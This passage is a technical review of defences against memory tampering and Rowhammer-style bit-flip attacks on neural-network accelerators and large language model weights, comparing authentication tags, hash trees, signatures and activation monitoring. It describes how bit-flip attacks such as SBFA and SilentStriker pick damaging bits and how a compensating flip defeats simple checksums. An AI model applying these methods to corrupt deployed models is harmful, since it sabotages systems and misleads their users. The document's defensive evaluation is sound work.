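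In return, the owner doesn't need to know anything about the network. ECC needs no ranking, training data or list of positions, and it doesn't need updating after retraining. Unlike defences that check only weights, it also protects activations, page tables and the biases that CoarseHammer attacks.

An attacker who controls the page tables no longer depends on the few bits that Rowhammer can flip, and can rewrite whole layers, along with any signatures or spare copies in GPU memory. Signatures stored on the chip would still expose the altered weights. But an attacker with full control of the host can switch off a check that runs in software, or leave the weights alone and change the network's outputs.

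Protecting page tables more strongly than the rest of memory would take little space. GPUThor targeted a 16-byte entry that covers 2 MB of memory. With entries like this, a table for all 48 GB of the A6000 takes less than 400 KB, though smaller pages and separate tables for each program would add to this. Even three copies would need far less memory than the 3 GiB that ECC already uses.

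## Authentication tags for memory blocks, tiles, layers and models

Error-correcting codes contain no secret, so they do not stop an attacker who can write freely to memory. Authentication tags depend on a key that never leaves the accelerator chip, so they protect data even if an attacker controls main memory, the buses and the host computer's operating system.

### Tags, version numbers and hash trees

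When the chip writes a block of data to memory, it also writes

tag = H_k(data, address, version number),

where H is a hash function and k is the secret key. When it reads the block back, it computes the tag again and compares the two. A random guess at an 8-byte tag is right about once in 1.8 × 10^19 attempts. With Crossfire's unkeyed digest, an attacker can test guesses on another computer. Here every guess has to go through the chip itself, and a wrong one raises an alarm.

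Including the address prevents an attacker from moving a valid block to a different place. The version number, which rises with every write to that address, prevents replay. Suppose the chip writes a feature map as version 5 and later overwrites it with version 6. If an attacker puts back the old data and the old tag, the chip computes the tag with version 6 and finds a mismatch. But if the version number is also stored in memory, the attacker can restore the old one as well, and the tags will match.

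A general-purpose processor can't easily avoid this problem. Programs write to memory in an unpredictable order, so every block needs its own version number, and there are too many to keep on the chip. The usual solution is a hash tree, in which the processor puts the version numbers in groups of eight and gives each group a tag. The tag depends on another version number one level up, which increases whenever anything in the group changes. These upper numbers are grouped and tagged in the same way, up to a root that stays on the chip. To replay an old block, an attacker would have to restore the old numbers at every level, including the root.

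Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) simulated a tree of this kind in *MgX*, based on the one in Intel's SGX, a system that shields programs from the rest of the computer. The tree stores one 64-byte line of version numbers for every eight 64-byte data blocks, which adds 12.5%. The tags of the data blocks add about as much again, and the upper levels of the tree a little more, for a total of roughly 27%. Memory traffic rose by 29% on average when four image networks processed images, and by 34% during training. Running time rose less, by 15% and 24%, because some layers spend more time calculating than waiting for memory. The "20-30% overhead" in the paper's introduction is a loose summary of these figures.

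### Why weights need less than feature maps

An accelerator runs a network in a fixed order, so it can work out the version numbers itself. If none of them are stored in memory, no tree is needed to protect them. This is the main idea of MGX (the spelling used in later papers).

Weights are the easy case because the chip reads them but does not change them during inference. All the weights of a model can therefore share one version number, which increases when the owner loads a new model. An attacker could replay only an earlier model, whose tags contain an outdated number.

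Feature maps are harder to protect, because the chip writes new ones for every image, often to the same addresses. Without a changing version number, a feature map from the previous image would still have a valid tag for its address. MGX builds the version number from the count of images so far and the layer number. A layer that writes partial results to memory several times gets several version numbers. Two registers on the chip are enough to track the current image and model. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the image, the accelerator can process 2^56 images before it needs a new key, which would take more than two million years at 1,000 images per second.

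The scheme gives each write a number not used before at that address, and each read uses the number of the latest write. Reads can happen in any order. They can also skip data, so the scheme works for networks that skip some calculations depending on the input.

The data's tags are then the only extra traffic. MGX has one 8-byte tag per kilobyte, which adds 0.8% to memory traffic. Hua and colleagues measured the same average increase for inference, and running time rose by less than 1%. But their comparison changes two things at once, since MGX drops the tree and makes the blocks 16 times larger. When Xuan and colleagues simulated MGX with 64-byte blocks, it still added about 12.5%.

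The running time also depends on whether the chip has enough circuits to compute the tags. Hua and colleagues give the size of an encryption and authentication engine, which handles about 1 GB per second, as 16.3% of the accelerator's lookup tables, the basic logic elements of a reconfigurable chip. AlexNet has about 62 million one-byte weights and ran in 16.5 milliseconds, so the chip would have to check roughly 3.8 GB per second, which would take about four engines.

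### Larger blocks, longer waits and wasted reads

The table below applies the storage formula to ResNet-18 with 8-byte tags. The last column is the time needed to read one unit at 20 GB per second, and the chip cannot finish checking the unit any sooner.

| Unit with its own tag | Extra traffic | Tags for ResNet-18 | Time to read one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 12.5% | 1.46 MB | 3.2 ns |
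| 512 bytes | 1.6% | 183 KB | 26 ns |
| 1 KB | 0.8% | 91 KB | 51 ns |
| Layer | below 0.01% | 168 bytes | up to 118 µs |
| Whole model | below 0.01% | 8 bytes | 584 µs |

A chip that never uses unchecked data must buffer each block until the check is complete. Qi and colleagues simulated this at 4 bytes per clock cycle. Increasing the block size from 256 to 512 bytes reduced the worst-case time overhead from 6.1% to 4.4% and increased the buffer for each data stream from 0.25 to 0.5 KiB. Using 8 KiB segments, each with a 16-byte tag, reduced the overhead only to 3.1% and required a 32 KiB buffer.

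Large blocks can also force the chip to read data it doesn't need. Accelerators load a layer in pieces called tiles, because a whole layer seldom fits in their on-chip memory. Suppose an accelerator produces a 56 × 56 feature map in tiles of 14 × 14 values, and the next layer has 3 × 3 filters. To compute a 14 × 14 output tile in the middle of the map, the chip needs a 16 × 16 input region, which extends one value beyond the tile on every side. If each tile has one tag, the chip must read nine complete tiles to check that region. For the whole feature map, it reads 19,600 values when it needs only 3,844, unless it can keep neighbouring tiles on the chip. Blocks of one row by 14 values reduce the total read to 8,680 values, but require 14 times as many tags.

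The shape of a block therefore matters as well as its size. Lee (2023) makes this point in slides on SecureLoop, a tool that plans the order in which an accelerator loads and computes the tiles, with an example in which using the whole tile as the block does not give the least traffic. According to *SecureLoop* (2023), the tool finds the best block for each layer and then adjusts the layers together, because one layer's output is the next layer's input. The resulting schedules were up to 33.2% faster than those of conventional planning tools, which ignore the overhead of cryptography.

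### One tag for everything a layer writes

Shrivastava and Sarangi, in *Securator*, a design from 2023, keep no block tags in memory at all. The chip still computes a 32-byte tag for every 64-byte block, but it immediately combines the tag with a running total by exclusive or (XOR). One total, W, covers everything that a layer writes. Another, R, covers the partial results that the layer reads back. A third, F, covers the data that the next layer reads for the first time. If nothing has changed in memory,

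W = R ⊕ F.

For example, a layer might write a partial result with tag t₁, read it back, add the contribution of another input plane and write the final result with tag t₂. Then W is t₁ ⊕ t₂, R is t₁ and F is t₂. If an attacker alters the final result before the next layer reads it, F changes and the equation fails. The next layer has to read all the blocks, but can read them in any order.

Securator also computes version numbers on the chip. For a layer with two input planes and three filters that stores its partial results after each plane, the version numbers are 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 for every tile position. Three parameters describe this pattern: how many times each number appears in a row, how high the numbers go and how many times the whole sequence occurs. Shrivastava and Sarangi found that the same parameters describe the patterns for the common ways of ordering a convolution or a matrix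 multiplication.

The check seems to miss some alterations when the chip reads the same input or weight block more than once. It combines tags with XOR, so equal tags cancel in pairs, and Shrivastava and Sarangi expect a total of zero after an even number of reads and a single copy of the tag after an odd number. Suppose the chip reads a block three times and an attacker alters it after the first read, changing its tag from t to t′. The total is then t ⊕ t′ ⊕ t′ = t, the same as for an unaltered block, even though two of the three calculations used wrong data. Checking the first read separately, as Securator does, doesn't help, because the block was still unaltered then. Adding the tags as ordinary large numbers would reveal the change, because t + 2t′ is almost certainly different from 3t.

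### How much faster layer tags are

Shrivastava and Sarangi compared Securator with other designs by simulating five image networks on a chip with 32 × 32 computing units. One of these designs was from *TNPU*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues. It replaces the hash tree over the network's data with version numbers for whole tiles, kept in the host processor's secure memory, but still has a tag for every 64-byte block. An 8 KB cache on the chip holds recent tags. The cache helps only a little, because a network mostly streams through its data, so a line of eight tags is no longer useful once the network has moved past the 512 bytes it covers. About 35% of lookups missed the cache.

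TNPU was 27% slower than an unprotected chip, and an SGX-like design was 45% slower. Securator was 20.56% faster than TNPU. If these percentages refer to running time, Securator took about 5% longer than the unprotected chip. In *Seculator*, a preprint of the same design, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2022) had reported a 22% slowdown for TNPU and a 16% gain over it, which also implies an overhead of about 5%, so the larger gain in the final paper comes from a worse result for TNPU.

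The simulated slowdown for GuardNN, another accelerator with version numbers for tiles, also changed, from 44% in the preprint to 75% in the final paper. Both figures are far above the roughly 3% that Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) measured on a prototype in *GuardNN*, though their figure is for encryption. The simulation used 64-byte blocks without a cache, so every memory access required a second one for the tag. GuardNN's designers favour 512-byte blocks, which Shrivastava and Sarangi consider impractical because the next layer would have to read the data in a matching order. The 75% therefore shows how much small blocks without a cache can slow an accelerator, but it is a poor estimate of the slowdown from GuardNN as designed.

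Securator's chip area is probably also larger than reported. The stated total of 4,210 square micrometres includes 3,900 for one encryption engine, but the design uses four in parallel.

### Reordered blocks

XOR gives the same result in any order, which is convenient when layers read data in different sequences but may let an attacker swap blocks undetected. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack on layer tags made by XORing block tags that depend only on the blocks' contents. Suppose blocks A and B have the tags 1010 and 0110, shortened to four bits. Their XOR is 1100 in either order, so the layer tag still matches after the attacker exchanges the blocks. The contents of each block are unchanged, but the layer now computes with a scrambled feature map or scrambled filters.

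The remedy is to compute each block's tag from its position as well as its contents. For example, A might have the tag 1010 in the first position and B the tag 0110 in the second, which gives an XOR of 1100. After an exchange, B has the tag 0011 in the first position and A has 1000 in the second. The XOR is now 1011, so the check fails. SeDA uses the address, version number, layer, feature map and block number to compute every tag. The address alone would be enough to detect an exchange, because no two blocks share one.

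Securator is not vulnerable to this attack because its tags include the layer, feature map, version number and position of the block. However, the attack could work against layer tags built from plain hashes, including hashes computed in software.

### Fitting blocks to the tiles

In SeDA, the chip computes a tag for each block, combines the block tags into a layer tag, and can combine the tags of all the weights into a single model tag. The fuller design that Xuan and colleagues published in February 2026 adds a tag for each tile. There are so many block tags that they have to be stored in main memory. Tile and layer tags can be stored there or on the chip, and the model tag stays on the chip. Tags for larger units reduce storage and traffic but not the amount of hashing, because the chip still has to process every byte.

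The choice of block still matters because a block can extend across the border between two tiles. The chip then reads it twice, and its tag would enter the XOR twice and cancel, so correct data would fail the check. Xuan and colleagues criticise Securator for ignoring such overlaps and the different tilings of neighbouring layers, although Securator's separate total for first reads addresses part of this problem. If a design counts only one of the two reads, it needs another way to check the second.

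SeDA takes its block size from SecureLoop's search. The 2026 design replaces the search with a short calculation. For two tile lengths l₁ and l₂ that overlap by o values, the length of a block is

gcd(l₁ − o, l₂ − o, o),

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides all three without a remainder. The chip does this separately for each dimension of the data. If one layer writes tiles of 12 values and the next reads tiles of 8, and they overlap by 8, the result is gcd(4, 0, 8) = 4. Three blocks fill a tile of the first layer exactly, and two fill a tile of the second. MGX had already chosen its block size by a common divisor, but of the number of bytes that the chip writes and reads at a time.

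In the earlier example, the next layer's input regions extend one value into the neighbouring tiles. This overlap of 1 makes the greatest common divisor 1, so each block is only one value wide and high. A block can still contain 64 bytes if it combines the values at one position in 64 feature maps. Storing a separate tag in memory for each block would again add 12.5% to the traffic. With layer tags, the blocks add no traffic, so fitting them exactly is worthwhile mainly because the chip combines their tags.

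### Results for a server chip and an edge chip

Xuan and colleagues simulated 13 networks, including image classifiers, speech recognition and recommendation systems, on two accelerators. The server chip is modelled on Google's first TPU, with 256 × 256 computing units, 24 MB of on-chip memory and 20 GB per second of memory bandwidth. The edge chip is modelled on Samsung's Exynos 990, a phone processor, with 32 × 32 computing units, 480 KB of on-chip memory and 10 GB per second of memory bandwidth. The table gives the average loss of speed and the extra energy for memory accesses, both relative to an unprotected chip.

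| Scheme | Speed lost, server | Speed lost, edge | Added memory energy, server | Added memory energy, edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-like tree, 64-byte blocks | 22.0% | 21.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| SGX-like tree, 512-byte blocks | 8.5% | 5.8% | 21.9% | 22.9% |
| MGX, 64-byte blocks | 10.9% | 11.0% | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| MGX, 512-byte blocks | 4.3% | 2.9% | 8.9% | 9.9% |
| Layer tags (2026 design) | below 1% | almost none | below 1.6% | below 1.6% |

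Layer tags increased memory traffic by 0.12% on the server chip and 0.03% on the edge chip, even though the simulation kept the tags in main memory. The slowdowns match those in *SeDA* to two decimal places, so either the new way of choosing blocks made no measurable difference or the researchers reused the earlier simulations.

The headline gains of 12.3% in speed and 87.6% in energy efficiency seem to come from a comparison with MGX at 64 bytes per block. Removing a 10.9% loss of speed makes a chip about 12.3% faster. The 87.6% is the reduction in the added energy on the edge chip, from 12.9% to 1.6%. The total energy for memory accesses falls by only about 10%, and the comparison excludes the energy for calculations.

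The speedup depends heavily on the baseline. Compared with MGX using 512-byte blocks, it is 4.5% on the server chip and 3.0% on the edge chip. Hua and colleagues designed MGX for even larger blocks, and at one kilobyte they measured an overhead of less than 1%, which leaves almost no room for a speedup. However, they used a different accelerator, whose access pattern may have suited large blocks better.

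Such differences between access patterns may explain why 512-byte blocks did worse here than calculated. Xuan and colleagues report that they reduced MGX's traffic by 3.59% on the server chip. If that means percentage points, the remaining overhead was 8.9%, which agrees with the added energy but is far above the 1.6% for the tags alone. They note that blocks of this size often don't line up with the tiles. The chip would then have to read whole blocks to use parts of them, as in the example of overlapping regions.

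### When the answer comes before the verdict

The chip can check a model tag only after it has read the last weight, so the result is not available until inference has ended. Layer tags cause a similar but shorter delay. Qi and colleagues classify both SeDA and Securator as designs that compute before verification. This avoids large buffers, but the chip may work with altered data for some time.

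Meanwhile, the effects of the altered data spread to later layers. If a layer computes a feature map from altered weights, the chip writes that map to memory with a valid tag, because a tag shows only that the chip wrote the data, not that the data are correct. The next layer's input check therefore passes. When a layer tag fails, the chip has to discard everything it has computed since it began reading that layer. It has to discard the whole inference when a model tag fails, and it can't tell which layer changed.

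For a small classifier such as ResNet-18, computing before the integrity check is complete may be acceptable as long as the chip withholds its answer until then, because little work is wasted if the check fails. If a system acts on intermediate results or sends out part of its answer early, the check may detect tampering too late.

Late checks are a particular problem when the data determine what the chip reads next. The chip has to wait for the check, because an attacker could steer its memory accesses if it used an unchecked address. Qi and colleagues simulated a table in which every entry gives the location of other data. The lookups added 6.07 percentage points to the running time when the chip had to wait for the tag of an 8 KiB segment, but only 0.41 points with the researchers' own design, which confirms smaller pieces as they arrive.

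For weights, a model tag saves very little memory compared with layer tags. ResNet-18 needs 168 bytes for the tags of its 21 layers and 8 bytes for a model tag. Saving 160 bytes on a chip with hundreds of kilobytes of memory hardly justifies waiting until the end of the network to check the weights, or losing the information about which layer failed. Even a network with 1,000 layers would need only 8 KB for layer tags.

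Neither kind of tag can repair corrupted data, so the chip has to fetch a clean copy from elsewhere. If a model tag fails, it has to fetch the whole model. A change in the lowest bit of an unimportant weight causes the same failure as a change that ruins the network, so an attacker who only wants to stop the accelerator can flip any single bit instead of searching for sensitive ones.

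## Checking the weights of large language models

A language model with 8 billion weights has nearly 700 times as many as ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) dismiss weight checks at this scale because "scanning billions of parameters is prohibitively expensive", but they give no measurement to support this. If they are right, most of the defences described so far are impractical for language models of this size, because those defences read every weight they protect.

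### Fluent wrong answers and single flips

The SilentStriker attack is hard to notice from a model's output, whereas earlier attacks turned the output into gibberish. Xu and colleagues search for bit flips that make the key words of a correct answer, such as "Everest" and "Himalayas", less likely while keeping the text fluent. In the 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 50 flips reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, from 65.7% to 7.6%. When asked for the tallest mountain in the world, the damaged model named Mauna Kea in a normal sentence. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of its GSM8K answers at 63 out of 100, compared with 66 before the attack.

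An operator could still discover the damage by asking the model questions with known answers. On 20 GSM8K problems, the intact model would get about 13 right and the damaged one would get one or two. But a model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a pass over the weights. Answers of 100 tokens therefore take 100 passes, even if the model works on all 20 problems at once, while scanning the weights takes one pass.

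In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) show that flipping one bit can ruin a model. To find such a bit, they multiply each weight's gradient by the largest change a flip can make without moving the weight outside its layer's normal range. For example, if a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1, flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768, which is out of range, but flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, which is allowed. They then test the 100 most promising flips. For a model with 14.8 billion weights, the whole search took 18 minutes on one GPU.

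They attacked seven models on two tasks and reported the best of three runs. With 16-bit weights, one bit flip reduced accuracy to 0% in every case. In the 8-bit versions, one flip in an 8-bit weight brought accuracy below chance in 11 of 14 cases, and the other three took between three and seven flips. One flip was always enough when the attack could also target the small arrays that these versions keep in 16 bits, such as normalisation weights. An accuracy of 0% on multiple-choice questions probably means the model no longer gives valid answers, so this damage would be much easier to notice than SilentStriker's.

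Checking only the most sensitive matrices, as HASHTAG does with layers, would leave some critical bits unchecked. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, many of the critical bits were in one weight matrix. When Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix from the search, they found 18 other single-bit flips that reduced accuracy to nearly zero, most of them in the corresponding matrix of the previous layer.

Checking only the top bit of each weight also becomes risky when weights have four bits. SilentStriker always flips the top bit of an 8-bit weight. In the 4-bit floating-point format that Xu and colleagues tested, the top bit is only a sign, and flipping it in 500 weights had no noticeable effect. Flipping a different bit can change a weight from 0 to 8 before scaling. When the most damaging bit was chosen for each weight, 40 flips were enough to do damage.

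### Storage for 8 billion weights

Llama-3.1-8B takes up 8 GB with 8-bit weights. It has 32 blocks with seven large matrices each, plus one matrix at the input and one at the output, so using one digest per matrix requires 226 digests.

| Check | Storage | Share of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 32-byte digest per matrix | 7.2 KB | 0.0001% |
| 2-bit signature per 512 weights | 3.9 MB | 0.05% |
| 2-bit signature per 8 weights | 250 MB | 3.1% |
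| 8-byte tag per 64 weights | 1 GB | 12.5% |

Storage is therefore no obstacle to checking every weight. The matrix digests would easily fit in the 480 KB of on-chip memory on the simulated edge chip in Xuan and colleagues' tests, but the 3.9 MB of signatures would not. The two largest options have to be stored in main memory, where an attacker can reach them, and the processor has to fetch them along with the weights.

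With a digest for each matrix, a checker can tell which one is damaged and restore its exact weights by reloading only that matrix. The largest matrices inside the blocks have about 59 million weights each, or 0.7% of the model. Reloading one from a solid-state drive that delivers 3 GB per second takes about 20 milliseconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the whole model.

### One extra pass over the weights

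A dense model uses nearly all its weights for every token. Scanning them for errors once every N tokens adds about 1/N to the weight reads, or 1% for N = 100. A bit flip can then affect up to N tokens before the scan finds it, or up to N tokens in each conversation if the server handles several at once.

Checking the weights on their way to the computing units avoids the extra reads and the delay, but the checker must process them as fast as the memory delivers them. The H200, a data-centre GPU, can read about 4.8 TB per second, so 8 GB can arrive in 1.7 milliseconds. SANAI's on-chip checker works this way. Rahaman and colleagues point out that its area does not depend on the network's size, although its work per inference grows with the number of weights.

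Liu and Chen measured how long a check takes in software. They implemented RADAR's two-bit signatures for groups of 512 weights on an H200 and recomputed all of them on every pass over the weights. The model first read eight prompts of 2,048 tokens each, then generated one more token for each prompt. The added milliseconds in the table are calculated from their percentages.

| Model | Weights | Reading the prompts | Added by the check | Generating one token | Added by the check |
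|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0 GB | 202 ms | 7 ms (3.4%) | 14 ms | 4 ms (31.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5 GB | 912 ms | 40 ms (4.4%) | 36 ms | 44 ms (123%) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 10.9 GB | 1,525 ms | 75 ms (4.9%) | 55 ms | 72 ms (131%) |

The check takes about the same time whether the model is reading prompts or generating text, but when it reads prompts, one pass over the weights processes more than 16,000 tokens.

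For the two larger models, the check covered about 150 GB per second. At that speed, checking 8 billion weights takes 53 milliseconds. Checking at every token would more than double generation time, but checking every 100 tokens would add only 1.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Checking once per second would take about 5% of the GPU's time, and once per minute about 0.1%.

These percentages depend on a slow baseline. Qwen2.5-7B took 36 milliseconds per token, although the H200 can read its weights in 1.4 milliseconds. On a server that took 5 milliseconds per token, the same scan every 100 tokens would add about 9%, and the operator might prefer to scan every 1,000 tokens. But the scan used only about 3% of the memory's bandwidth, so a better program could probably run much faster.

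A simple checksum may not be enough against an informed attacker. Liu and Chen tested three bit flips, each of which ruins a language model on its own, and assumed that the attacker knows RADAR's full configuration. In each case, one more flip in the same group restored the signature without reducing the damage. A cryptographic hash prevents this but takes more computation per byte. Guo, Liu and colleagues reported in 2021 that verifying hashes in real time could slow a network by up to a factor of seven, a problem they aimed to solve with their ModelShield defence.

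GPUs can speed up hashing by working on many blocks of weights at once. *Sentry* (2025) uses a hash tree, which repeatedly combines the digests of separate blocks into one. One version first copies the entire model into a continuous stretch of memory, so an 8 GB model needs 16 GB. The copy alone would take about 23 milliseconds at the 700 GB per second that the paper cites for modern GPUs, because the GPU has to read and write every byte. Hashing each layer in place avoids both the copy and the extra memory.

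For models that use integer arithmetic, a method with less overhead might be to include a secret vector, as in the layer checksums, in every batch of inputs. The GPU would multiply it by each weight matrix along with the ordinary inputs, and the program would compare a hash of the result with a stored hash. The check would require no extra reads of the weights. In floating-point models, rounding could change the result slightly, so an exact comparison might fail.

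The claim by Xu and colleagues is therefore reasonable for a separate software check at every token, but not for periodic scans. This also holds for the edge devices they have in mind. If a device reads 50 GB per second, a scan of 8 GB takes at least 160 milliseconds, but generating each token also takes at least that long. A check that ran five times slower than the memory would add only about 5% to generation time if it ran every 100 tokens.

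An operator can also scan the weights once after each answer and release it only if the scan passes. The scan would catch any flip that happened while the model was generating the answer, unless the attacker reversed it before the scan. However, users would no longer see the text as the model generates it.

Scans have a higher relative overhead for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. If a model uses a tenth of its weights per token, a full scan every N tokens increases weight reads by a fraction of about 10/N. Xu and colleagues tested only dense models. They note that mixture-of-experts systems often move groups of weights in and out of memory, which makes it harder for an attacker to find a weight and keep it corrupted. A program could check each group's digest whenever it loads the group.

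### Signatures on model files

Many developers already sign their models, but the signatures protect only the files. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, has a standard called Model Signing. Under it, the developer lists a cryptographic hash for every file of the model, including weights, settings and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and signs the list. NVIDIA uses the standard for its published models. IBM gives users of its Granite models a command that checks the downloaded files and confirms that the signature is IBM's.

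Checking a model's signature protects against someone who replaces or alters the model before it reaches the user. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* also describes a public log of signatures, which helps a company notice if an insider releases a model in its name.

OpenSSF recommends checking the signature each time the model is used. For a server, this normally means when it loads the model, which may then run for weeks. A bit flip in GPU memory doesn't change the model file, so checking the file again would not detect it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes how to hash models that are too large for GPU memory by loading one piece at a time. But if the pieces come from storage, the hashes don't cover the copy that the server is running.

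The signed hashes often can't serve as references for a memory scan, because many programs convert 16-bit weights to eight bits while loading them, or divide them between several GPUs, so the bytes in memory differ from those in the file. The program should compute its own digests immediately after loading a verified file. The signed file is still a trusted source for those digests and for replacing a damaged matrix.

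### Spreading large activations

A defender can also make each flip less harmful. A flip changes a layer's output by the change in the weight times the activation that the weight multiplies. Liu and Chen traced three single flips that ruined language models and found that each hit a weight that multiplies an unusually large activation. In one layer of OPT-125M, a small language model, one input channel reaches about 6 while the channels around it stay between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same flip can change the output 30 times as much there. In Llama-2-7B, one such flip raised perplexity from 5.18 to about 21,800.

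Their defence, Rotated Robustness, spreads each large activation over many channels. It multiplies the activations X by a matrix Q and the weights W by Q's transpose. Q is orthogonal, which means that QQᵀ is the identity matrix, so the output stays the same apart from rounding:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The basic step replaces the values a and b of two channels with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, so 6 and 0 both become 4.24. After d rounds, the original value is spread over 2^d channels, and its contribution to each is smaller by a factor of 2^(d/2). With 4,096 channels and 12 rounds, a value of 6 contributes about 0.09 to each channel. Channels with large activations go through every round and most others through fewer, which saves time. The defender rotates the weights once in advance, and the model rotates the activations as it runs.

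Instead of signatures, the defence stores six bytes per input channel of each matrix to describe the rotation. For Llama-3.1-8B, that would be about 7.5 MB, nearly twice as much as two-bit signatures for groups of 512 weights. Across four models, Liu and Chen measured a storage overhead of 0.097% to 0.584%. Reading prompts took 5.2% to 14.1% longer, and generating a token took 0.5% to 9.8% longer. For Qwen2.5-7B, generation took 4.8% longer, which is about the same overhead as running the RADAR check every 26 tokens.

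Without protection, progressive bit search needed at most 18 flips to raise the perplexity of any of the eight models above 100. With Rotated Robustness, it needed 79 flips for OPT-125M and 99 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the other six models were still below that level after 100 flips. None of the four models in the random-error test failed in 1,000 trials each. An existing rotation method for compressing models did about as well on the five largest models, but it slowed the reading of prompts more, by 13.9% to 68.2%.

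Liu and Chen also calculated how many flips an attacker who knows the rotation would need to reproduce the three single-flip failures: 1,906 for OPT-125M, 6,133 for Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 for Llama-2-7B. They caution that other attacks may need fewer, and their own results confirm this. In OPT-125M, progressive bit search found 79 other flips that also pushed perplexity above 100.

Rotated Robustness protects only the large weight matrices. It leaves out the normalisation weights, which CoarseHammer attacks, and the scale factors that convert 8-bit weights back to their real values. In Llama-3.1-8B, these arrays take up about 6 MB. At 150 GB per second, a program could check them in 0.04 milliseconds per token.

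The rotation also does not detect bit flips, so they can accumulate unnoticed. Adding periodic scans would detect them, and the scans could be less frequent because the model would tolerate more flips between them.

### Watching the activations

BARE-AI, by Rahaman and colleagues, monitors activations instead of reading the weights. Its on-chip performance counters record statistics such as how many of a layer's activations are close to zero, how often extreme values occur and how far the activations have drifted from a stored clean profile. The overhead depends on the number of layers and statistics, not on the number of bit flips.

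Rahaman and colleagues report 2.4% to 2.6% more energy, 3.4% to 3.9% more chip area and 9.3% to 11.9% more inference time for four image networks. With 20 counters, the added time fell to 6.3% and detection accuracy was 93.6%. They give no measured running times for language models, where the relative overhead could be lower because a language model does more arithmetic for each activation. Llama-3.1-8B performs about 5,000 multiply-accumulate operations per output value of its large matrices, compared with fewer than 400 for ResNet-50.

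BARE-AI detected attacks less reliably on language models than on image networks. In the main tests with 100 or 200 flips, its detection rate was 82% for Llama-3.2-1B, 84% for Qwen3-0.6B and 74% for BERT-Large, an older language model. A digest of the weights would have detected practically all of these attacks. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that BARE-AI also detects small changes poorly. For flips in the fraction bits of floating-point weights, it missed 15% to 20% and had a false positive rate of 10% to 15%. They argue that such flips do correspondingly little damage.

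Repair remains the weakest part for language models. On a test with two possible answers, Llama-3.2-1B was 27.6% accurate after repair, below the 50% expected from guessing. For 8-bit models on the MMLU exam, the paper lists accuracies of 35% before repair and 12% after it for Llama-3.2-1B, and 20% before and 15% after for Qwen3-0.6B. Either the repair made these models worse, or the after-repair figures are improvements rather than final accuracies.

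BARE-AI could be more useful as a trigger for a scan. At the speed Liu and Chen measured, a scan would show within about 50 milliseconds whether the weights had changed. If the scan used matrix digests, it would also identify which matrix to reload, and reloading would restore the exact weights. A false alarm would then cause only a short pause instead of a repair that alters healthy weights.
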